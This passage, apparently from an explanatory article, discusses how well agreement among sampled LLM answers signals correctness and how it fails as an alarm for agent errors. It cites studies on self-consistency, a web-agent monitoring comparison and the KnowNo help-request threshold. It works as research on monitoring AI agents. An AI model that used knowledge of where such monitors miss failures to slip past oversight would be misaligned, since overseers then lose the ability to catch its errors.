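| Error rate of one vote | Needs more than five votes | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009% | practically never |
| 50% | 56% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 93% |
| 90% | 7% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.09% | practically always |

The alarm is useful on steps where the model's answers vary. When the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, the vote ends quickly and the step looks easy.

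Experiments confirm that agreement among a model's samples can be weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1's samples mostly agreed on 77% of science questions. The model was wrong on 48% of those questions and 52% of all the questions, so high agreement barely predicted whether an answer was correct. Agreement was a better guide on competition mathematics, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, especially for two smaller models from the same family. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three extra samples all supported the wrong answer in four of nine trivia errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet.

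Reasoning can make unanimity even less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five question sets. In the same study, weighting votes by signs of confidence, such as the model's token probabilities, did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set.

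In web agents, disagreement about the next action catches few failures. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested several alarms on 1,576 runs. An alarm counted as successful only if it stopped a failing run at or after the decisive error.

| What the alarm used | Failing runs caught, up to 5% false stops | Up to 20% false stops |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled actions | 4.8% | 11.2% |
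| Disagreement about aims, actions and expected results | 18.8% | 33.3% |
| Recorded behaviour, such as loops and error messages | 19.0% | 43.0% |

The record of the agent's past actions was at least as useful as repeated sampling, and it required no extra model calls. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong calendar button at step 8, but its samples disagreed most at step 11, when it was already dealing with the consequences. At that step, ten samples chose seven different targets.

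Developers can use examples with known answers to set the threshold at which an agent asks for help. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a model scores several possible actions. The designers choose a score threshold that the right action will pass with a set probability on instructions like those in the examples. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help. The guarantee is an average over instructions, so it can hold even if the robot is confidently wrong on a few of them every time. An error rate of 1 in 10 million would require about 10 million examples.

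Unanimous steps therefore need occasional checks against other evidence, such as a test or an outside source. If an agent checks 3,000 randomly chosen unanimous steps and finds no errors, the error rate among unanimous steps is at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That upper bound is still 10,000 times the error rate that a million-step chain can tolerate.
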